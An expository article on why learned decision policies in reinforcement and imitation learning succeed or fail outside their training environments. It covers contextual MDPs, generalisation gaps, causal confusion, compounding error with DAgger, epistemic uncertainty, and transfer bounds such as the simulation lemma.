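# How learned decision policies generalise beyond their training environments

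## What does it mean for a learned policy to work outside its training environments?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to the action it takes. Engineers can write one by hand, as they do for a thermostat, or use a training procedure to search for one. A policy found by training is called a learned policy, and it is usually a neural network with so many parameters that nobody can tell why it succeeds by reading them. Learned policies control robots and cars, play games and operate software. Designers train them in one set of environments and then use them in others, and researchers who study generalisation ask when a policy that performs well in the first set will also perform well in the others.

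For a long time, researchers mostly overlooked this question. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much research tested a policy in exactly the environment it had trained in, such as a single Atari game, whereas researchers test image classifiers on images held back from training. Policies with excellent scores often failed when researchers altered the game slightly or changed the random seed that set its starting position.

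### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels along pavements. The state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, where the pedestrians are and how wet the paving is. The observation is the part of the state that the robot's camera captures. An action is a command to the wheels. After each action, the state changes and the designers' scoring rule assigns a numerical reward, such as 10 points for reaching the customer, minus 5 for a collision and minus 0.1 for every second on the way. An episode is one delivery, and the return is the total reward over the episode. A 40-second delivery without collisions therefore has a return of 10 − (40 × 0.1) = 6.

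These parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy that receives only observations may also use a memory of earlier observations.

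In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and the training procedure adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. *UrbanVerse* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for a pavement robot this way in 160 simulated street scenes built from city-tour videos. The policy received camera images and the relative position of the goal, but no map. *UrbanVerse* then tested the policy on a commercial delivery robot in 16 real streets it had not been trained on, with routes averaging about 25 metres. The robot reached the goal in 77.1% of trials.

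Imitation learning needs no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert's actions and use ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that reproduces them (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Unlike in photograph labelling, the policy's own actions determine what it observes next, so a small steering error can bring the robot to a position near the kerb from which no human driver recorded a correction. A low error on the demonstrations therefore does not guarantee success once the policy is in control, as *Physical AI* (2026) warns.

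### Contexts and the generalisation gap

A single MDP describes one version of the world, so describing several versions requires a family of MDPs. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) defined such a family in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, and most later work builds on their definition. They had websites in mind, where a visitor's age, location and device influence how the visitor reacts but don't change during the visit. They called such background variables the context. A contextual Markov decision process is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of possible contexts, S and A are the states and actions that all versions share, and M is a function that assigns to each context c an ordinary MDP, M(c), with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. For the delivery robot, c might specify the street layout, the friction of the paving, the weather and the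 customer's address. The context stays constant within an episode but can change between episodes. Kirk and colleagues let the context alter the observations too, so a new camera also counts as a new context.

Training then uses one set of contexts, C_train, and testing another, C_test. Write J(π, C) for the expected return of policy π, averaged over the contexts in C. The test return is J(π, C_test), and the generalisation gap is

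Gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

If the robot averages 6 on its training streets and 2 on the test streets, the gap is 4. There can be a gap even when the training and test environments come from the same source. In Procgen, a suite of video games that Kirk and colleagues use as their main illustration, a random seed determines each level, and the standard procedure trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. The training levels don't differ systematically from the rest, but 200 are few enough for a policy to overfit. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general claim that, with a limited number of training contexts, maximising the training return typically yields an overfitted policy, even if those contexts are a fair sample of the test distribution.

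The context includes the start and goal as well as the buildings and obstacles. To check for overfitting, Liu and colleagues also trained policies directly on their ten simulated test scenes, then tested them there on altered routes. These policies succeeded in 26.5% of runs, compared with 41.9% for the policy trained only on the 160 other scenes.

A worthless policy can have a generalisation gap of zero. A robot that never leaves the depot, for example, scores equally badly everywhere. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will also tend to have a gap near zero. An easy test set can shrink a mediocre policy's gap or make it negative. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies first by test return, with the gap as a supplement. The gap is still useful to someone about to use a training method in a new setting, because a small gap gives some assurance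 that performance will not fall far below its level in training.

Neither number distinguishes a bad policy from a hard street. Suppose the test streets are so steep that the best possible policy gets a return of only 4 there, against 6 on the training streets. A policy that matches the best one in both places still has a gap of 2, even though no policy could do better. Regret accounts for this by measuring how much less a policy achieves than the best possible policy in the same environment. Hallak and colleagues defined it over a series of episodes, as the sum of the optimal returns for each episode's context minus the sum of the rewards that the agent collected. They compare the agent with one that knows the context from the start, which is a severe standard because a real agent loses some reward in every episode before it has identified the context.

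Sometimes a policy cannot work out which context it is in. Biedenkapp gives a minimal example in *Contextual Intelligence*. The context c is 0 or 1, the action a is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the two contexts are equally likely, and a policy that does not receive c chooses action 1 with probability q. Its expected reward is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. A policy that receives c can earn 1 every time. More training cannot close this gap, because the first policy lacks the information it needs to choose correctly. But if the episode lasts several steps and the policy can remember its first reward, it can infer the context after one try.

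### What can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort changes by the part of the interaction in which they originate. They write the probability of one step as a product,

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Each factor can change while the others stay as they were. If the robot sets out from a different depot, the starting conditions p(s) have shifted. A camera mounted lower down changes p(o | s): the street is the same and the picture of it differs. Wet leaves change p(s′ | s, a), since the same braking command now stops the robot later. If the company decides that parcels must go to the customer's hand instead of the doorstep, the reward has changed, and with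 it the goal. The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), covers the machinery that runs the policy, for example a cheaper chip that rounds its parameters to fewer digits.

The data may not reveal the source of a shift. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts 70% of its episodes on the left, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, only 30% of episodes start on the left, and the camera swaps left and right. The observation "left" still occurs 70% of the time, so a monitor that tracks only observations detects no change, although both the starting positions and the camera have changed. The error becomes detectable once the agent moves, because the image moves the wrong way.

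Their definition is narrower than common usage. Under it, a robot that drifts into unfamiliar states through its own steering errors has not undergone distribution shift, because the way the world works has not changed. *Physical AI* calls the same event a policy-induced shift. The broader usage, which counts any difference between the training data and the data encountered in use, is more convenient here. But the narrow definition is still useful because it separates unfamiliar data from a changed world, and the two call for different remedies.

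Changes also differ in how the policy must respond to them. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) start from a base task, "put carrot on plate", and ask whether each change would make an expert act differently. A new tablecloth changes the image but not the expert's movements, so the policy has to ignore it. Moving the carrot changes both the image and the movements. A heavier carrot that looks the same changes only the movements, and camera images can't reveal the difference in advance. A policy that is insensitive to changes in the image could pass every tablecloth test but would fail when the carrot is moved.

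### How far the change goes

The mildest test uses fresh samples from the training distribution, such as new Procgen levels from the same generator. For other tests, the distance from training depends on which values of each factor training covered. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator that has two settings, friction and gravity. In training, one setting at a time varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test at friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is interpolation, since it falls within what training covered. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 combines two values that each appeared in training, but never together. Friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5 is extrapolation in one factor, and friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation in both.

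New combinations deserve their own category because a policy that handles slippery paving and heavy parcels separately can still fail when it carries a heavy parcel on slippery paving. If the two conditions never varied together in training, the policy had no chance to learn how their effects interact. Generalisation is harder still when a factor's values have no order. A new friction value can fall between two others, but there is no halfway point between a bollard and a dog. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to unseen categories as the most difficult case.

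A context is out-of-distribution if the training distribution never produced it, or did so very rarely. New levels from the same generator are therefore not out-of-distribution, even though the policy has never seen them. Recent experiments separate the two cases. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses non-overlapping sets of contexts for training, interpolation and extrapolation.

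### Zero-shot use and adaptation

A zero-shot test allows no further training in the new environment, so the policy's parameters stay fixed, though its behaviour may still change. For example, if a robot slides at the first corner, a policy with memory can brake earlier at the next. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot as long as it happens within one episode. Wibowo and colleagues call it adaptation, because the policy uses experience from after the change. Both descriptions are right, so the useful questions about any reported result are whether the parameters changed and how much experience the policy had of the new environment.

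Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, distinguish three cases by how much of what an agent has learned still holds in a new environment. If the rules of the environment are unchanged, the agent should be able to reuse what it has learned directly. If only some of the rules still apply, it needs a limited amount of new learning, and it must learn any rules it has never encountered from scratch. Zero-shot performance matters even when the agent can learn later. For example, a delivery robot has to be tolerably safe on its first day in a new town.

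### Causal models and interventions

On rainy days the robot's camera shows umbrellas and the paving is slippery. A policy could learn to brake early whenever umbrellas appear, and this would work in training. If a shop hands out parasols on a dry afternoon, that is an intervention, an outside change to one part of the process that generates the data while the rest stays the same. A causal model describes which variables influence which, and can predict the effect of such a change. In the causal model for this example, rain brings out umbrellas and wets the paving, but umbrellas do not affect the paving, so the robot does not need to brake early. Correlations alone give the wrong prediction, because umbrellas and slippery paving always occurred together in the training data. Causal notation distinguishes the two situations. P(slippery | umbrellas) is the probability of slippery paving on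 days when umbrellas happen to be out, and P(slippery | do(umbrellas)) is its probability when somebody has put them there. Many of the shifts described above are interventions on one factor of the robot's world.

### Three senses of "unexplained"

People who call a policy unexplained may mean that it succeeds but nobody can say why. Its engineers can list the training data and the algorithm, but they cannot say which features of the street the network responds to or why the response works.

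They may also mean that the policy itself cannot state a reason, as with a network that outputs only wheel speeds. A language model that operates software can give a reason when asked, but this may not help its engineers understand the action, since the stated reason need not describe the computation that selected the action.

Or they may mean that the policy contains no usable model of its environment, so it maps observations to habitual actions without predicting what would follow from them. This is a claim about the policy's internal workings, and it can be true when the other two are false, or false when they are true. For example, a network that its engineers don't understand might still contain an accurate predictor, while a hand-written reflex has none, even though everyone understands how it works.

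A world model, which predicts the state that follows from each state and action, can be accurate where it was trained and useless in a nearby environment. Mesbah and Wu trained two agents with such models in one room of a simple simulated building and measured the prediction error in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. They report log₁₀(E_new / E_train), where E_new is the error in the new room and E_train is the training error, so a value of 1 means ten times the error. When the models received the agent's coordinates and heading, errors rose in the unseen rooms, most of all where the coordinates lay far outside the training range. When they received distances to nearby obstacles, errors stayed much more stable, and with both kinds of input the result fell in between. Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that distances were a favourable choice, because moving to another room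 leaves them largely unaffected. The experiment was also small, and they measured prediction error rather than return. Still, both agents had a world model in the full technical sense, and its usefulness in another room depended heavily on how the observations described the room.

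## Why do policies that succeed in training fail after small changes?

Mesbah and Wu's world models became inaccurate just one room over, and policies can fail after similarly small changes. A policy may have memorised its training levels, or it may rely on a signal that was only correlated with the right action. It may drift into states that its demonstrations didn't cover. It may also repeat a wrong choice indefinitely, because the choices it learned were never wrong in training. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which one caused the failure.

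### Memorised levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a video game called CoinRun to measure how many levels a policy must train on before it can play new ones. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. Only the coin earns a reward, so the score reflects how often the policy reaches it. As in Procgen, random seeds can generate an almost unlimited number of levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on a fresh level in every episode, for 256 million steps each. They then tested the policies on new levels from the same generator.

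| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the three-layer network and the deeper one both played those levels almost perfectly but scored about 33 points lower on new ones. This gap fell below 2 points with 4,000 training levels for the deeper network and 16,000 for the three-layer network. Excess capacity is therefore a poor explanation for the memorising, since the deeper network generalised at least as well in nearly every comparison. The number of levels required also depends on the game. In a maze game where the policy's input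 was only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around the agent, the gap was still almost 12 points with 16,000 training mazes, and removing it took about 128,000.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the exercise on the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Policies overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, every training episode went through the same levels in the same order, moving on after each success and ending at the first failure, roughly as researchers had long trained policies on Atari games. The policies became competent at the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, test performance showed that they had learned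 almost nothing about the game in general.

Further training can make a policy perform worse in new environments. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on only 50 levels of Procgen's maze game. Its return on new levels fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it had started from.

Training on more levels cannot correct for a pattern that all the levels share. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a policy that runs right gets the same score as one that seeks coins. Later researchers moved the coin so that the two policies would score differently.

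### A cue that accompanies the right action

Extra information can make a policy worse. The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two networks are trained to imitate a human driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame that shows braking, so the first network can predict the driver's action from the light and ignore the pedestrian ahead. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy itself has braked, so a policy that waits for the light never starts to brake.

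A low error rate can hide this completely. If the human switches between braking and not braking once every 50 frames, the rule "do whatever you did in the last frame" agrees with the human 98% of the time. Its errors all fall on the frames where the human starts or stops braking, which are the frames that matter for safety.

The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also measured the effect in five standard tasks, including a simulated one-legged robot and the Atari game Pong. They added the expert's previous action to the policy's input, as a small digit in the corner of the screen in the Atari games. For comparison, they trained control policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, without the extra cue. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the control policies approached the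 expert's reward, while those with the cue needed many more demonstrations or failed outright. In Pong, the policy with the cue predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the control did but played worse.

The same pattern appears in driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path. The policy with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When driving, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), but the counts varied so much that they are weak evidence alone.

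To remove the false cue, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then let it play using different subsets of inputs and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On the two simplest tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. In Pong, the method kept the inputs that encoded the ball and paddles and discarded those that encoded the digit. The demonstrations alone could not identify the false cue, because only the policy's own play separates it from the situation that normally goes with it.

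Researchers dispute whether "causal" is the right word. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, point out that in these experiments the network receives every variable that influences the expert. There is no hidden common cause, so P(action | state) equals P(action | do(state)), and plain behaviour cloning would recover the expert given unlimited data covering every state. They attribute the failure to feedback combined with either limited data or a network that cannot represent the expert. Through feedback, a policy that brakes by mistake receives "braking" as its next input and keeps braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead models the road hazard as a hidden variable that causes both the braking and the light. The two accounts differ on whether the hazard is visible in the policy's input. More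 and better-spread demonstrations should eventually help if it is visible, but Spencer and colleagues agree that no quantity of recordings will help if it is hidden. The measured results fit both accounts, since some of the policies with the cue improved with more data and others did not.

### Errors that compound

Small mistakes can carry a policy cloned from an expert into states the expert never demonstrated. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can therefore grow with the square of the episode's length.

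Let an episode last T steps, and let e be the average rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert, measured in the expert's own states. Count a cost of 1 for every step on which the policy does something wrong. Until its first mistake, the policy has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and e still applies. Summed over T steps, the probability that it makes a first mistake at some point is at most Te. After that it may be in a place the expert never visited, where e gives no information, and in the worst case every remaining step is wrong. There are at most T of those, so

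expected extra cost ≤ Te × T = T²e.

With episodes of T = 100 steps and an average error rate of e = 0.001 per step, the policy has at most a one-in-ten chance of making a mistake in an episode, and a mistake can spoil up to 100 steps, so the bound is 10. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, about half the episode remains after a mistake on average, and the worst case is closer to 5.

Some problems come close to this worst case. In an example by Kääriäinen, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output. One mistake therefore makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With the same T and e, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 wrong outputs per sequence, although the program makes a mistake only once in a thousand steps when its input is correct.

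*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner runs its current policy, an expert labels each state the policy reaches with the correct action, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. After enough rounds, the data cover the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

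For a policy with error rate e in its own states, the bound is different. Imagine that the policy controls the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Now move the handover one step later. Only one decision has changed hands. On average over the episode, that decision is wrong with probability e. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. Each move of the handover then adds at most ue on average, and it takes T moves to get from an episode run entirely by the expert to one run entirely by the policy:

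expected extra cost ≤ uTe.

If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the bound is Te, or 0.1 in the example. If a delivery robot brushes the kerb, the expert might need five bad steps to recover, so u is 5 and the bound is 0.5. If the robot rolls into a canal, u may be as large as T and the bound is T²e again. DAgger therefore helps most where recovery is possible. Its policy also has to keep the error low over a wider range of states than the expert visited, which may be harder for the same network.

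Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and contained hardly any recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the policy cloned from an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its data contained no examples of getting away from one at close range.

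The quadratic cost is a worst case, and on many tasks the cost grows more slowly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can achieve a cost proportional to T. The proof assumes a deterministic expert that the network can represent, one policy used at every step, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises low probabilities for the expert's actions. The result is consistent with T²e being the best guarantee possible from e alone, because it instead bounds the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. That probability depends on the number of demonstrations and the range of policies under consideration, and an episode containing a departure adds at most T to the cost. If the expert acts randomly, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general.

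Spencer and colleagues had already found that plain cloning solved the benchmarks then in common use, because the networks could represent the experts. They expect cloning to do poorly when the network cannot represent the expert and the expert never visits some of the states that the policy reaches. They consider an intermediate case common in practice, in which the expert visits all of those states at least occasionally. If the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the loss from cloning is at most TCue. Demonstrations that include some recoveries lower C, which is one reason flawless demonstrations can be worse training data than ones that contain mistakes.

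### Uncertainty that training hides

A policy can also fail with perfect observations and without any drift. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so training favours the map. If the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have worked better.

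Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images with ten possible labels. In each episode, the policy sees one image and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the policy tries again with the same image, for up to 20 guesses. They trained a policy on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This policy always gave the same answer to the same image, so whenever its first guess on a new image was wrong, it repeated that guess until it reached the limit.

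Suppose the training data justify a probability of 0.6 that a new image shows a shirt, 0.3 that it shows a coat and 0.1 that it shows a pullover. Always guessing "shirt" has an expected return of

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−20) = −8.

Guessing "shirt", then "coat", then "pullover" gives

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.5.

Elimination in order of probability is the best strategy here. Repeating a wrong guess can only lose a point, and trying more likely labels first shortens the episode on average. A policy without memory cannot eliminate anything, but it can guess at random. If it chooses label i with probability qᵢ, and i is correct, it makes 1/qᵢ − 1 wrong guesses on average. The expected number of wrong guesses across all labels, weighted by their probabilities pᵢ, is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ, minus 1. This is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. In the example, the policy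 would guess "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "pullover" 19%, for a return of about −1.7 if the time limit is ignored. On the training images, where the right label is known, the repeating policy did as well as a version that eliminated wrong answers, so the training score did not favour elimination.

In formal terms, let D be the evidence from training and P(M | D) the probability that the true environment is M, given that evidence. Many environments fit the same training data and differ in contexts that training did not include. The expected test return of a policy π is then its average return over all of them:

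J_test(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D).

This is the return that π would collect if each episode took place in a randomly drawn environment whose identity was hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process), in which the unobserved part is the identity of the environment. Although the zoo map shows where the otters are, a robot with limited training is in the same position as one whose map is partly blank. The equation holds only if the probabilities assigned to the environments before training were reasonable, and nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for image-based tasks.

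A policy can be optimal in almost every candidate environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose pressing a button earns 1 per step in 99 of 100 equally likely environments and loses 200 per step in the other. Always pressing has an expected reward of 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per step, and pressing at random half the time loses only half as much. The best policy may not be optimal in any candidate environment. If there are two equally likely environments and two buttons, each of which earns 1 in a different environment and loses 2 in the other, the policy should press neither button.

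This may explain why Cobbe and colleagues found that, in CoinRun, random actions during training improved scores on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting did. Random behaviour gives a policy without memory some chance of escaping its mistakes. But a policy should act at random only where its training left real uncertainty, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness everywhere can fail badly. Their method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between each policy and a combination of all four. With 200 training levels, it clearly beat a standard algorithm on three of four Procgen games and matched it on the fourth.

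### Large pretrained policies

The experiments above used small networks trained from scratch, mostly on games. They do not show how often the same failures occur in large policies pretrained on broad data, but some of the theory applies to networks of any size.

Compounding error has the clearest recent support. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as a robot's movements are, a simple cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with episode length, even if the expert and the physical system are both stable and smooth. A deviation that grows by 10% per step, for example, is almost 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps. More expressive policies can reduce this growth, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can prevent it. But if the physical system may be unstable, no method that learns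 only from recordings can rule out exponential growth, even with a larger network.

When actions are discrete, as in a language model that chooses one token at a time, the growth is at most polynomial. Foster and colleagues also ran simplified text-generation experiments with transformers, the networks behind current language models. Imitation quality depended little on length, though the results were less clear-cut than in their control tasks. Runaway drift is therefore a more serious concern for cloned robot policies than for cloned language models.

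Pretraining changes the other failures to different degrees. Broad data make it harder for a policy to succeed by memorising a few hundred situations, although fine-tuning on demonstrations from a single kitchen could bring the problem back. More recordings do not reveal a hidden common cause. A model that keeps its earlier attempts in memory has the information to rule out wrong answers, but it will do so reliably only if training rewarded this. Because the success rate alone does not show why a pretrained policy fails after a small change, researchers need controls like those above: masking the suspected cue, comparing the policy's errors in the expert's states with those in its own, and checking whether it repeats an action that has just failed.

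## What must stay the same for success to transfer?

Every policy does badly in some environments, however it was trained. Any guarantee that a policy will transfer therefore depends on an assumption about what the new environment shares with the training environments.

### No policy works everywhere

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction unlike any in its training. The customer could live to the left or to the right, so a policy that turns left succeeds in some possible towns and fails in others. If a route has ten such junctions and nothing in training favours either turn, every policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, averaged over the possible towns.

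Theorists call the general version of this point a no-free-lunch theorem. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves one for a learner that must label each input 0 or 1 after seeing the correct labels for some of them. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the labels it has seen carry no information about the rest, so it is wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average, whatever its method. At least one labelling must therefore be at least this hard for it. Another learner could still make no errors on that task if it happened to start with the right labelling. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) states the general result that every learner fails on some tasks at which other learners succeed.

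An unknown goal causes the same difficulty even if the agent knows exactly how its environment works. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent can move between two states and is rewarded for being in one of them, but doesn't know which. Its best worst-case strategy is to alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable reward under either goal.

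These proofs cover every conceivable environment, including towns where braking makes the robot speed up. Real environments are much more regular. An assumption about transfer excludes some environments, and a policy can then do well in all the rest. The assumption may also have a drawback, because Kirk and colleagues expect that improving generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.

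### Contexts from the same distribution

The most familiar assumption is that the test contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts. The training contexts are then a random sample, and sampling theory limits how misleading they can be. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and take a policy that somebody fixed before looking at the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, its average return over n contexts is within

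√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of its true average, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 200 contexts and 95% confidence, this is about 0.10.

A trained policy does not meet the condition, because training selected it for doing well on those same contexts. If training could have selected any of N policies, the 2 in the formula becomes 2N. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^32,000,000 policies, and the formula then requires about 1.1 billion contexts for an accuracy of 0.1. The deeper network in CoinRun needed only a few thousand levels. Such bounds are valid but far too pessimistic to explain practical results. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, call them very loose for reinforcement learning, where a learner usually has few environments and many samples from each.

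The guarantee also covers only the average return. If 1% of towns have an unfenced canal and the robot drives into it every time, that average falls by at most 0.01, even though a company operating in one of those towns loses every robot.

For certain families of contexts, no learner can find the optimal policy for each context without experience of it, so the most it can aim for is good average performance across them. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this result to agents that learn from a fixed data set, so its goal is a small generalisation gap instead of an optimal policy for every context.

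### Overlap between old and new situations

The distribution can also change, as long as the new situations are ones that training covered. Let d_train(s) be the share of time that the training data spend in state s, and d_new(s) the share that the policy spends there in the new environment. Suppose that d_new(s) is never more than C times d_train(s). If the policy's error in each state stays the same, then

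average error in the new environment ≤ C × average error in training,

because each state's error now counts at most C times as much as before.

For example, suppose the robot makes a wrong decision on 0.1% of its training steps, and rain accounts for 2% of those steps. In the new town it rains 40% of the time, so C is 20 and the error rate is at most 2%. The robot reaches this limit if all of its training errors occurred in rain, because its error rate in rain was then 5%, and 40% of 5% is 2%. Rain was rare in training, so those errors had little effect on the average.

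If it never snowed in training, any snow in the new town makes C infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys results for learning from fixed data in which a similar ratio, the concentrability coefficient, determines how much data a learner needs. If the coefficient is infinite, a learner cannot reliably improve its policy without further assumptions, however simple the environment is otherwise.

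Overlap doesn't help if the right action in a familiar state has changed. A robot that moves from Britain to France may encounter states it has met many times, but the traffic now comes from the other side.

### Small changes in the dynamics

If the dynamics have changed only slightly, a policy's return should change only slightly too. The simulation lemma bounds this change. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. The lemma uses a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If each step's reward is between 0 and R, the return is at most R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

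Suppose a policy runs in two environments with the same rewards. It moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s) in the old environment and P′(s′ | s) in the new one. Suppose also that in every state these distributions differ by at most e in total variation, so moving at most a share e of the probability between outcomes turns one into the other.

Write V(s) for the policy's expected return from state s in the old environment and V′(s) for the same quantity in the new one. Each is the immediate reward r(s) plus the discounted return from the next state:

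V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V′(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P′(s′ | s) V′(s′).

Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract γ Σ P′(s′ | s) V(s′). The rewards cancel, which leaves

V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P′(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P′(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V′(s′)].

The first sum is the cost of one changed step. At worst, a share e of the probability moves from a state worth R/(1 − γ) to a state worth nothing, so this term is at most γeR/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the differences at the next state. If D is the largest difference at any state, this term is at most γD. The same argument works with the environments swapped, so

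D ≤ γeR/(1 − γ) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ γeR/(1 − γ)².

With R = 1 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the largest possible return is 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

The actual loss can't be that large. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step in the old environment. In the new one, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a trap, after which it earns nothing. The expected return falls from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − 0.99γ), a loss of about 0.8 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. The lemma overstates the loss because its proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even though a robot already in the trap cannot fall in again.

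Lobel and Parr removed this double counting. They tracked the share of probability that the two environments still have in common. Each step preserves at least 1 − e of it, so at least (1 − e)ᵗ remains after t steps, and only the rest can have lost any reward. Adding up the largest possible losses gives

Σ γᵗ R [1 − (1 − e)ᵗ] = R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

This equals the loss from the trap, so nobody can prove a smaller bound from e, γ and R alone. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress must come from training simulators differently, because a sharper analysis of the same quantities would gain little.

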